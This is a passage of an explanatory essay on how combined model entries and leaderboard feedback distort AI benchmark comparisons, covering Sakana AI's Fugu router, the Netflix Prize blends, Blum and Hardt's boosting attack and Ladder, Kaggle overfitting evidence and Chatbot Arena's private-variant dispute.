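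Zoom published no ablation for either test. Without a run in which GPT-5.2 or Gemini went through the same stages alone, readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from using two companies' models, how much from the Z-scorer and how much from extra attempts.

According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), the AI engineer Max Rumpf criticized the announcement for a different reason, complaining that Zoom had merely strung together API calls (requests to other companies' models). The article describes Zoom's system as a "traffic controller" for AI. Because AI companies compete to own the strongest model, a reader could easily take the headline to mean that Zoom had trained one.

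Huang's posts are open about the other companies' role. The first thanks OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by name and argues that no single model can be best at every task. Customers who want accurate meeting summaries have little reason to care who trained the models, and selecting well among them is a useful service.

That defence is weaker if customers don't get the system that was tested. A note under the second post describes the scores as research results and says Zoom may still be testing the models for use in its product. UC Today also points out that customers who keep their data on Zoom's own servers have access to fewer models. The 53.0% therefore supports a claim about Zoom's research system, but it is weak evidence about the assistant inside a Zoom meeting and almost no evidence about Zoom's own small models.

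### How Sakana AI trained Fugu

In June 2026, the Tokyo company Sakana AI sold a combination of models as if it were a single one. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. Fugu sends each request to one model, and Fugu Ultra divides the work among several. Their pool includes Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Fugu builds on *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to coordinate seven others. *TRINITY* trained fewer than 20,000 of the coordinator's parameters. At each turn, the coordinator chose one of the seven models and assigned it to plan the work, do it or check it. The process ended when a checker accepted the answer or after five turns.

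On three of four tests, Trinity scored nearly as high as a router that always picked a correct answer when any single model had one. Ordinary routers do far worse, and Trinity probably benefits from reading earlier answers before choosing the next model. Xu and colleagues also gave the single models five times as many tokens, a control that many such studies omit. Trinity still made about 12% fewer errors on MATH-500 than the best single model.

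Fugu drops the roles and keeps the choice of model. Sakana AI trained it in two stages. In the first, every model in the pool answered each training question several times, and Sakana AI recorded its average success rate r. A formula turned these rates into target probabilities:

p(model j) = exp(rⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(rₖ / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the target favours the best model. If three models succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time and τ is 0.3, their targets are 67%, 24% and 9%. Fugu learned to predict these targets from the question. The targets provide more information than the name of the best model alone, because they also show when the second choice is nearly as good.

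The second stage used whole programming tasks, with files to edit and tests to run. Sakana AI made many slightly altered copies of the router, let each one direct the work, and averaged the most successful copies to start the next round. This evolutionary method requires only the result of each task, success or failure, so nobody has to label the best model for each step. Fugu can also switch models between steps of a long task.

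Fugu Ultra follows the design of *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to divide problems and delegate the parts. Fugu Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a subtask, a model to do it and the earlier results that this model may read. In training, a plan received a reward of 0 if the program could not read it, 0.5 if it ran but led to a wrong answer and 1 if it led to the right answer.

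In one of Sakana AI's examples, from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, Fugu Ultra had GPT-5.5 build a package server and then had Opus 4.8 check it for problems. Opus found that GPT-5.5's successful connection test had reached a leftover server instead of the new one. GPT-5.5 then used Opus's list of faults to finish the job. A router that chose one model at the start could not have solved the task this way.

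### Fugu's scores beside its own models

The table gives the best score among the three named models on each benchmark, then Fugu's and Fugu Ultra's scores with their lift in brackets.

| Benchmark | Best named model | Fugu | Fugu Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8, 69.2 | 59.0 (−10.2) | 73.7 (+4.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5, 78.2 | 80.2 (+2.0) | 82.1 (+3.9) |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88.5 | 92.9 (+4.4) | 93.2 (+4.7) |
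| LiveCodeBench Pro | GPT-5.5, 88.4 | 87.8 (−0.6) | 90.8 (+2.4) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.8, 49.8 | 47.2 (−2.6) | 50.0 (+0.2) |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Opus 4.8, 84.2 | 85.1 (+0.9) | 86.6 (+2.4) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.3 | 95.5 (+1.2) | 95.5 (+1.2) |
| SciCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.9 | 60.1 (+1.2) | 58.7 (−0.2) |
| τ³ Banking | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 20.6 | 21.7 (+1.1) | 20.6 (0.0) |
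| Long Context Reasoning | GPT-5.5, 74.3 | 74.7 (+0.4) | 73.3 (−1.0) |
| MRCRv2 | GPT-5.5, 94.8 | 86.6 (−8.2) | 93.6 (−1.2) |
| Average | 72.8 | 71.9 (−0.9) | 74.4 (+1.5) |

Fugu Ultra beat all three models on seven of the eleven tests, with its largest gains in programming. But a 1.2-point difference on GPQA-Diamond is only two or three questions out of 198.

GPT-5.5 had the best average of the three models, 70.5. As on Russian SuperGLUE, the comparison is with a look-up table that sends each benchmark to its best model. The table would have averaged 72.8, which is higher than Fugu's average. Fugu Ultra beat GPT-5.5 by 3.9 points, and the table would have beaten it by 2.3. The table has the advantage of hindsight, and an average over such different tests is crude. Still, knowing which model suits which benchmark would be enough to get most of Fugu Ultra's overall gain.

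The individual comparisons are also uneven. Sakana AI ran its own systems but took most of the other scores from the models' developers or from public leaderboards. On LiveCodeBench, it fixed a bug that made the testing software reject some valid programs, then compared its results with scores from the testing company Vals AI. On SciCode, it updated software packages that had caused correct solutions to fail, and again used outside scores for the other models. These fixes are sensible, but they may have raised only Fugu's scores.

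On SWE-bench Pro, the difference may have the opposite effect. Fugu scored 10.2 points below Opus 4.8, a model it could have chosen every time. Either it routed tasks badly or the plain harness Sakana AI used gives lower scores than Anthropic's. If the harness is the reason, Fugu Ultra's 4.5-point gain is an underestimate. The comparison on LiveCodeBench Pro is cleaner because Sakana AI ran all the models itself. Fugu Ultra gained 2.4 points there.

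Some of Sakana AI's other experiments also used the same set-up for every system. In one, each system spent about 14 hours improving the training of a small language model. Fugu Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774 and the best single model 0.9781, but each system had only three runs, and the variation between runs was larger than that difference. Fugu Ultra had a much clearer lead in another experiment, scoring 0.776 against the best single model's 0.642. In that one, the systems wrote programs to recover the reading order of 25 old Japanese letters with scattered writing.

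Sakana AI's report has no ablations. It has no results for Fugu Ultra with only one model in its pool, or for a single model given as many calls as Fugu Ultra, so the effect of mixing models remains unknown.

### Cost, secrecy and Fugu Ultra v2

The report also gives no prices. 新智元's *Fable平替登顶真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes widely varying user experiences. One tester built a small game with Fugu Ultra in 22 minutes for $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85. He still preferred the game Opus made. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school waited 30 minutes for a scene he considered all right but not as good as Fable 5's.

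Training can take cost into account directly. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a similar system to direct nine commercial models. The reward for a right answer ranged from 0.9 to 1.0, rising as cost fell, while a wrong answer received at most 0.1. A cheap wrong answer therefore always scored below an expensive right one. The system averaged 77.0% on 13 benchmarks, about 16% better than the strongest rival workflow, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question. Fugu Ultra's reward, by contrast, does not include cost.

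新智元's main objection is that Fugu relied on Opus rather than beating it. Sakana AI also treats the models used for each request as a trade secret, so customers can't see which model's answer they are paying for. 新智元 accepts that combining models helped, since Fugu Ultra beat every model in its pool on SWE-bench Pro. Fable 5, which was outside the pool, scored higher, at 80.0.

Sakana AI released a second version in September. *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) claims the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, without Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra in the pool. One of the five, SWEFish, is Sakana AI's own test. The widest margin it reports is on Chartography, a chart-reading test, where Fugu Ultra v2 scored 48.3, Fable 5 29.5 and Opus 5 27.3.

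If those scores are comparable, a combined entry can beat a stronger model that it has no access to. But the announcement doesn't list the models in the pool. It excludes three by name, so the pool could still include other strong closed models such as Opus 5. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate the lift, or tell whether the 48.3 comes from good coordination or from one model that reads charts well.

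The same release included Fugu Max, which uses more open models and costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Sakana AI says the output price is 40% to 60% lower than those of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. A system with a lower price per token can still cost more if it uses more tokens to reach the same answer. Lee's comparison of $3.33 with $7.69 is more informative because it gives the total cost of answering the same questions.

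## Fitting a combination to the leaderboard's own feedback

Stacking learns its weights from labelled examples published by the organisers, but an entrant can also learn weights from leaderboard feedback without seeing the test answers. With some scoring rules, this takes one submission per model and a little algebra, and it produces the best weights for the test items themselves.

### From scores to blend weights

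Suppose a test asks for numbers, such as the stars that viewers gave to films, and the server scores each file by root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. Let y be the list of N hidden answers and p an entrant's predictions. Then:

RMSE² = Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)² / N

Multiplying out the squares gives:

N × RMSE² = |p|² − 2(p·y) + |y|²

Here |p|² is the sum of the squared predictions, |y|² is the sum of the squared answers, and p·y is the sum of each prediction times the right answer. Rearranging gives:

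p·y = (|p|² + |y|² − N × RMSE²) / 2

The entrant knows p and N, and the server returns the RMSE. Only |y|² is missing, and the entrant can find it by submitting a file of zeros. The first two terms of the expanded formula are then zero, so |y|² equals N × RMSE².

To blend k models, the entrant looks for the weights w₁ to wₖ that give the smallest squared error. The least-squares solution satisfies one equation for each model j:

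w₁(pⱼ·p₁) + … + wₖ(pⱼ·pₖ) = pⱼ·y

The entrant can calculate every product on the left from the models' own predictions. Each product on the right comes from one leaderboard score.

For example, take two films with hidden ratings y = (4, 2). The entrant submits three files:

| File | Predictions | RMSE returned | N × RMSE² | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (0, 0) | 3.162 | 20 | \|y\|² = 20 |
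| p₁ | (3, 3) | 1.000 | 2 | p₁·y = (18 + 20 − 2) / 2 = 18 |
| p₂ | (5, 0) | 1.581 | 5 | p₂·y = (25 + 20 − 5) / 2 = 20 |

The two equations are then:

18w₁ + 15w₂ = 18

15w₁ + 25w₂ = 20

The solution is w₁ = 2/3 and w₂ = 0.4. The blend predicts 2 + 2 = 4 for the first film and 2 + 0 = 2 for the second. The entrant has recovered both hidden ratings exactly, although neither model predicted either one correctly.

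Combining two predictors on two items is the extreme case, because two weights can fit any two numbers. Almost any pair of files, even random ones, would have produced a perfect score, so the score is not evidence of the models' quality. With a million items, two weights can do little to fit individual answers, and a perfect fit would generally require a million different files.

As a rule of thumb, fitting k weights to N answers makes the squared error on those answers look too small by a fraction of about k/N, and makes the error on new items larger by about the same fraction. The risk of overfitting therefore depends on how many files an entrant blends relative to the number of test items.

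### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a system that could predict customers' film ratings with an RMSE at least 10% lower than that of its own system, Cinematch. Contestants could download about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films and had to predict 2.8 million more, which Netflix had split at random into two halves. A team could submit once a day, and the public leaderboard showed its RMSE on one half, the quiz set. The other half, the test set, would decide the prize. Contestants didn't know which ratings belonged to which half.

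Blending soon became standard. The blogger nlathia (2007) noted in *Netflix* that BellKor, a team from AT&T, won the first annual progress prize with an 8.43% improvement by combining 107 sets of predictions. The same team also took second place as KorBell, probably using a second name because submissions were limited to one a day.

Teams found that a weak model could be worth adding if it captured a pattern the others did not. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010), a contestant's account, describes a model that used only the day of the week. It was terrible by itself, but people gave slightly lower ratings on Mondays, so it could improve a blend of models that ignored the day. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, who used the contest in a course at Caltech, graded students' models by how much they improved the class's blend.

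Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, applied this idea to training. They produced 101 sets of predictions one after another and stopped training each model when its blend with all the earlier ones was most accurate. In large ensembles, this often meant continuing to train a model after its own error had started to rise, because the blend's error was still falling.

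Teams also merged to pool their models. One of them, the Grand Prize Team, offered newcomers a share of the prize worth almost $7,000 for each 0.0001 they took off its RMSE. Sill joined and contributed a blending method whose weights depended on how many ratings a customer or film had. The team's next official submission lowered its RMSE from 0.8626 to 0.8613.

The eventual winner, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, was a merger of three teams. It first used a form of stacking, fitting weights on the probe set, 1.4 million ratings that Netflix had published with their answers. It then fitted a linear blend using quiz-set scores, as in the derivation above.

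Töscher and colleagues explain that the team retrained its models with the probe ratings included before making the final predictions, which lowered their RMSE by 0.003 to 0.009. After that, the quiz set was still a fair test of these models, but the probe set was not. The calculation needs |p|² for the quiz ratings alone, which contestants couldn't identify. Because Netflix split the 2.8 million ratings at random, half the total for all of them is a close estimate.

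In June 2009 the team passed the 10% mark, and Netflix gave everyone 30 days to submit final entries. At the deadline The Ensemble, a rival team formed by a merger, led the public leaderboard by 0.0001.

| System | Quiz RMSE | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0.9525 |
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 0.8567 |
| The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 0.8567 |

The two teams tied to four decimal places on the test set, and the rules gave the prize to the earlier submission. Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) puts the time between the submissions at 24 minutes. The winning blend improved on Cinematch by 10.06% on the test set, slightly less than its 10.09% on the quiz set.

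These scores also show roughly how much the winners had overfitted the quiz set. Their RMSE was 0.0013 higher on the test set than on the quiz set. Cinematch's was 0.0011 higher, though nobody had tuned it to the quiz scores, so the test set was evidently a little harder. That leaves about 0.0002 for overfitting, which is no larger than the possible rounding error. The k/N rule predicts a similar gap of about 0.0003 for a blend of 500 predictors fitted to 1.4 million ratings. Fitting a blend to leaderboard feedback did almost no harm here because the quiz set was so large.

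Netflix never put the full winning ensemble into production, although its chief executive, Reed Hastings, had told Fortune in 2009 that the winning approach ought to make the company's recommendations twice as good. FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes the company as saying that it had tested some of the new methods offline and that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Its attention had also moved to other kinds of personalisation. Netflix did use some algorithms from the contest to predict ratings, and was still using them in 2015, but star ratings mattered less once it could see what people were streaming.

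### The boosting attack

In the Netflix Prize, contestants combined real models. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that an entrant can get a high leaderboard score without any model at all. Their "boosting attack" works on yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit many files of random answers.
2. Keep the files that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept files, and submit the result.

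A test with five questions shows how this works. Three random files happen to get three answers right each:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| File A | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 60% |
| File B | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 60% |
| File C | no | yes | yes | yes | no | 60% |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 80% |

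The arithmetic is the same as for a vote among independent models that are each slightly better than chance. But these files are better than chance only on the leaderboard's own questions, because the attacker chose them for their scores on those questions.

On 1,000 questions, a random file typically gets between 484 and 516 right. Files that score above 500 average about 513, or 51.3%. If m such files vote on n questions, the majority's accuracy is roughly:

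Φ(0.8 × √(m/n))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 files and 1,000 questions, this gives 79%.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a simulation of this size. The attacker reversed every answer in submissions that scored below 50%, so that the vote could include them. Within about 1,000 submissions, the leaderboard score rose from 50% to 80%. Discarding the low-scoring submissions would have left only about 500, for which the formula gives a score of 71%.

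An attacker could do even better on this test by changing one answer at a time and checking the score, which would reveal all 1,000 answers in about 1,000 submissions. But boosting is faster at first, reaching about 60% after 100 submissions, compared with 55% for the one-at-a-time method. Boosting also works when the server rounds its scores, as long as the rounding isn't too coarse. Blum and Hardt prove that k submissions on a test of n questions can raise accuracy above one half by an amount proportional to √(k/n), even if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions.

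The entrant learns nothing about other questions from the attack. Blum and Hardt simulated a test with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The attacker's final file scored well above chance on these 4,000, but stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, limits what each score reveals. The organisers choose a step size η, such as one percentage point, and the server does the following for each team:

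1. It scores the new submission privately.
2. If the score beats the team's best published score by more than η, the server rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it.
3. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again.

If a team's best score is 80% and η is one point, a submission that scores 80.6% still shows as 80%, and one that scores 81.4% shows as 81%. This gives the boosting attack very little information. After a random file sets a new best score, few later files beat it by enough to change the display, and the attacker can't tell which of the others were above average.

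The guarantee covers a team's best score so far, rather than every submission. With high probability, the published score differs from the true accuracy of the team's best submission by at most a constant times:

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions k appears only inside a logarithm, so a team can submit thousands of files without adding much error, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow with √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k / n).

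The guarantee is strong in theory but too loose for many real benchmarks. Zheng estimates that a precision of 0.1 takes about 1,000 test items and a precision of 0.01 takes about a million. By the same rule, the smallest Russian SuperGLUE test, with 154 items, would support steps of about 19 points, and the largest, with 18,892 items, would support steps of about 4 points. With steps that large, most teams near the top would appear tied. Smaller steps may work well in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

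Choosing η in advance is also difficult, so Blum and Hardt provide a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically with a statistical test. They replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The automatic Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, with a few changes in the top ten. It therefore did little harm to honest entrants, although this contest had little overfitting to prevent.

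Zheng found a way to beat the automatic version. The attacker starts with a file that is half "yes" and half "no", then changes one "yes" to "no" and one "no" to "yes" in each new submission. The automatic step shrinks when two files are nearly identical, as these are. Correcting one answer would raise the score by exactly the required step, which isn't enough, but correcting two raises it by more. When both changes are correct, the server publishes the higher score and the attacker keeps them.

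The original Ladder has a different weakness, because it assumes that each team has only one account. An entrant with M accounts gets M separate streams of feedback, and Zheng shows that the error bound grows with the cube root of M. If an attacker opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder reveals as much as an ordinary leaderboard. BellKor's second team name suggests that multiple accounts are a practical concern too. Blum and Hardt mention an alternative that avoids this assumption by running the algorithm once for each place on the leaderboard rather than once for each team.

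### Why Kaggle contests showed so little overfitting

The best evidence on ordinary contests is much more reassuring than the boosting attack might suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle shows entrants their scores on a public part of the test set and uses a private part for the final ranking. If entrants had overfitted the public part, their private scores should have been lower than their public ones.

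Public leaderboard scores mostly weren't inflated. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores were usually close, and the differences went in both directions. Five competitions had larger gaps, but these had small test sets or a public part that differed systematically from the private one. In one of the five, the hidden data came from only seven people's brain recordings.

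The top entries are a harder test for overfitting to the public leaderboard, because their makers had the most reason to tune them. Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top 10% of submissions in the four largest accuracy contests. In an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions, the top entries' public scores were about one percentage point higher than their private scores. In a speech-recognition contest with 24,263 submissions, the top entries scored slightly higher on the private data than on the public data.

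The public part of that speech test had only 3,171 items. For one attacker making the same number of random submissions to a yes-or-no test of that size, the boosting formula predicts a public score of about 99%. The leaderboard may therefore not have been safe from such an attack, but the entrants were not attempting one.

Several differences probably explain this. Kaggle entrants train their models on real data, so they can usually raise their scores more easily by improving the model than by guessing the hidden labels. Their models also resemble each other, often because they use the same software, so thousands of submissions amount to far fewer independent attempts. Many tests have more than two possible answers, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that this makes overfitting harder. Entrants also know that the private part decides the prize,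 so they have little to gain from overfitting the public part.

Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation. An entrant who keeps a change only if it clearly raises the score is, in effect, following the Ladder's rule voluntarily.

A related problem arises when developers choose a model's settings, such as how fast it learns, by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best validation score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed such searches from several earlier studies and found that in about 40% of them, at least some of the apparent progress did not carry over to new data.

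The Kaggle results also don't show that leaderboard rankings are reliable at the top. A one-point error matters little when entries differ by ten points, but the leaders may differ by much less. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis because close scores can change order by chance. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, but note that this needs more research. Most of the benchmarks in the previous sections are far smaller.

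### How submissions leak information to other teams

Many research leaderboards stay open for years and have no separate private test set to decide the final ranking. One example is MS MARCO, a pair of Microsoft leaderboards where search systems rank passages or documents for thousands of real queries. The organisers withhold the correct results. In *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (2022), Lin, Campos and colleagues, who run the leaderboards, warn that every submission leaks information about the hidden answers and the leaks accumulate across teams.

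Suppose the leading team publishes its code, and ten other teams run it with different random seeds. One of them will probably take the lead by luck. Each team has made only one submission, but together they have tuned the random seed on the test set. This overfitting doesn't require anyone to behave badly, since sharing code is normally good scientific practice that lets others check a result.

A combined entry can exploit these leaks more directly. Lin and colleagues describe an entrant who merges the top few submissions. The merged entry would probably take first place, and whenever someone submitted a better system, the entrant could add it and retake the lead. The organisers consider this tuning on the test set, because the entrant chooses systems by how well they scored against the hidden answers. They encrypt submissions partly to prevent it.

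They compare this with the last months of the Netflix Prize, when leading teams merged their ensembles, and argue that the contest had by then lost its value for scientific progress. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Netflix teams agreed to share their work and a separate test set confirmed that their gains were real. In both cases, though, a group could keep raising the top score mainly by collecting other people's models.

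Some entrants also tested systems under vague team names and asked the organisers to add their real names only when the scores were good. Lin and colleagues say that they exaggerated some descriptions for clarity, but that their concerns come from behaviour they observed.

Despite these leaks, the rankings seem fairly stable. In an earlier analysis, the organisers randomly resampled the test queries many times (bootstrapping) and found that the order of entries changed little. This shows that the rankings don't depend on a handful of queries. It is weaker evidence against overfitting than a test on new queries would be, because every resampled test still consists of queries that teams have been submitting results on for years.

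### The best of many private variants

An entrant can overfit a leaderboard without blending anything, by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best. Each measured score is the variant's true score plus some noise, and the highest score is likely to belong to a variant with lucky noise. If M variants are equally good, with true score μ and independent normal noise of standard deviation σ, then:

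expected highest score = μ + c(M) × σ

The factor c(M) is 0.56 for 2 variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Its growth slows as variants are added, so the first few raise it most.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes, where Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test variants privately and withhold the scores of those they didn't release. Meta tested 43 in total, including those on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard, and Google tested ten on the main one. The researchers saw no private tests by academic groups. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

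To see how much chance contributes, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. A 17-point lead on the Arena's scale means winning about 52% of votes. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap this size is ordinary for two copies of the same model. This supports the researchers' main point, because a company that could choose between the copies would publish the higher score.

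They also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Because the versions differed, some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

The paper's simulations are less convincing. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing twenty. These figures can't both be right for the same set-up, since testing more variants should increase the gain.

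LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that implies noise of about 5 points, compared with about 10 in Singh and colleagues' experiment with identical copies. With noise of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 20 points. The size of the bias therefore depends heavily on how many votes each variant gets.

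LMArena also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Most importantly, it said the Arena keeps collecting new votes after a model's release, so the part of the score that comes from luck shrinks. For developers that had tested more than ten variants at once, it promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

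The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and the noise has one of 6, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10, and the best of 27 variants will score about 20 points above average. About 64% of that, or 13 points, is real, and the other 7 disappear with new votes. The operators see the 13 points as a benefit because the leaderboard has helped the developer find the model that users prefer.

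That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the scores are false, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about fairness. A developer who tests one variant gets neither the 7 lucky points nor the 13 real ones. Even if the two companies' models were equally good on average, the leaderboard would still rank the company with more private tests higher.

Private testing also gives developers more of the Arena's prompts, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles the Arena. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Unlike selection, this training changes the model itself, though the researchers found little benefit on other tasks.

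The published score may not belong to the model that people can download. Meta's entry for Llama 4 was a version customised for human preference. The Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, and then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

LMArena's point about new votes doesn't apply to benchmarks with a fixed test set, because every variant answers the same questions and no new data corrects a lucky score. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3 points. If twenty equally good variants made independent errors, the best score would be almost 6 points too high on average. Variants of one model share most of their errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but even 2 points would exceed Fugu Ultra's 1.2-point gain on that test.

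## How combined entries distort comparisons, and when that is gaming

A developer who publishes the luckiest of many variants gets a score that would fall on new questions. Combined entries often don't have this weakness. The winning Netflix ensemble, for example, kept nearly all of its gain on ratings that nobody had tuned it to. Critics object to them for a different reason, in four steps:

1. Readers take an entry's rank as evidence of how good a model is.
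2. Combining models, or running one model many times, can change the rank without changing any model.
3. Readers often can't tell from the leaderboard that this has happened.
4. The rank therefore misleads them about the models.

The conclusion follows only where the first three steps hold, and none of them holds for every reader and every entry.

### What readers take a rank to mean

Leaderboard operators and reporters encourage people to read scores as facts about models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of a widely quoted index, describes a weighted average of nine tests that people can use "to compare language models". News coverage is often less careful. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, many outlets compared its 99.9% on a reasoning test with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from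 a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores came from different test setups, and admits that her own publication had made the same comparison.

A company choosing a service may read a rank differently, because it wants to know how often the service will answer correctly and may not care how many models are involved.

These two readings conflicted in June 2026, when Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected to the ranking of closed services that can route a request to a second model or fall back on one. The reply was that the index compares services. That reasonably describes what testers can measure, since they send questions to a company's interface and may not know which model answers. But it fits poorly with the methodology for version 5.0 of the index, which came out in October and still refers to comparing language models.

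In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the meaning of a word in a sentence. Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked 297 of the 4,861 questions (6.1%), so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback for those. The combined score was 95.2%, compared with 95.3% on the questions that Fable 5 answered itself.

The second model therefore did not make Fable 5 look more accurate, but it did hide the refusals. If the researchers had counted the blocked questions as wrong, the score would have been about 89.5%, below the 90.7% of the much cheaper GPT-5-mini. The mixed score was statistically level with those of the two other leading models. Philippov and colleagues made the substitution themselves and labelled it in their results. Nearly all the blocked questions came from two documents, so a fallback could affect the score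 much more or much less on another test.

### When combining changes the order

Combining outputs distorts a comparison when only one side does it. Suppose Model A scores 80% and Model B scores 78%. The makers of B then run it many times on each question, take a vote and report 81%. B now ranks first, although A is still the better model. If the makers of A had done the same and gained about as much, they would have reported about 83% and A would have stayed first.

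*Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports an audit by VIDRAFT, whose FINAL-Bench entry leads 11 of Hugging Face's official leaderboards. On AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, FINAL-Bench is listed at 100 and its nearest rival at 97.70. But the 100 is a "maj@16" score, meaning the model answered every question 16 times and only its most common answer counted. Its average accuracy was 98.75%.

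If the test has the usual 30 questions, an average of 98.75% means that 6 of the 480 answers were wrong, and no wrong answer was common enough to win the vote on its question. The rival's 97.70% doesn't match a whole number of correct answers out of 30, so it is probably an average over several runs, which estimates the model's score on a single run. Comparing the two averages keeps FINAL-Bench first but cuts its lead from 2.30 points to 1.05, so more than half of the published lead came from voting.

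Running a model several times is not suspicious in itself. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times and reports how often a single attempt succeeds. The repeated runs make this estimate steadier without raising it. Voting, by contrast, uses the extra runs to correct answers, so the score measures a different way of using the model that requires several runs per answer.

A small gain can change the order of a leaderboard. FINAL-Bench led four of its 11 leaderboards by less than half a point, and one by 0.05. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, its lead was 0.12 points, with a standard error of about 0.42. Ensembles typically gained one or two points on older language tests, which would be enough to reverse leads this small. But combining often doesn't raise a score, so a reader can't assume that the top entry got there by combining.

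### Missing labels

Hugging Face lets developers report their own scores and add notes on how they got them. VIDRAFT found that 16 of the 33 first-place entries from other organisations had no notes. None of the 1,108 entries it checked had the mark verifying that the test had run on Hugging Face's own computers. VIDRAFT has an interest in making its rivals look less open, and it had filled in the notes for all 11 of its leading entries. But the audit is more believable because VIDRAFT's own entries lacked the verification mark too. Many SWE-bench Verified submissions also lacked a usable model label.

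Some combined entries are easy to recognise. The team behind Golden Transformer called itself Avengers Ensemble, and Zoom thanked the companies whose models it used. The problem usually arises when people copy a leaderboard row, which lists only a name and a score and omits whatever the entrant explained elsewhere.

### Weak baselines

Even a well-labelled entry can look better than it is if its rivals ran under worse conditions. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) examined the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with four model releases in one week of September. The companies often ran their own new model and took the other scores from leaderboards or each other's announcements. Marie does not object to copying a score from the same setup, but the new model may get the latest harness and the highest reasoning effort while its rivals' scores come from older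 or cheaper runs.

On AutomationBench, a test of office software tasks, the differences are too large to ignore:

| Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

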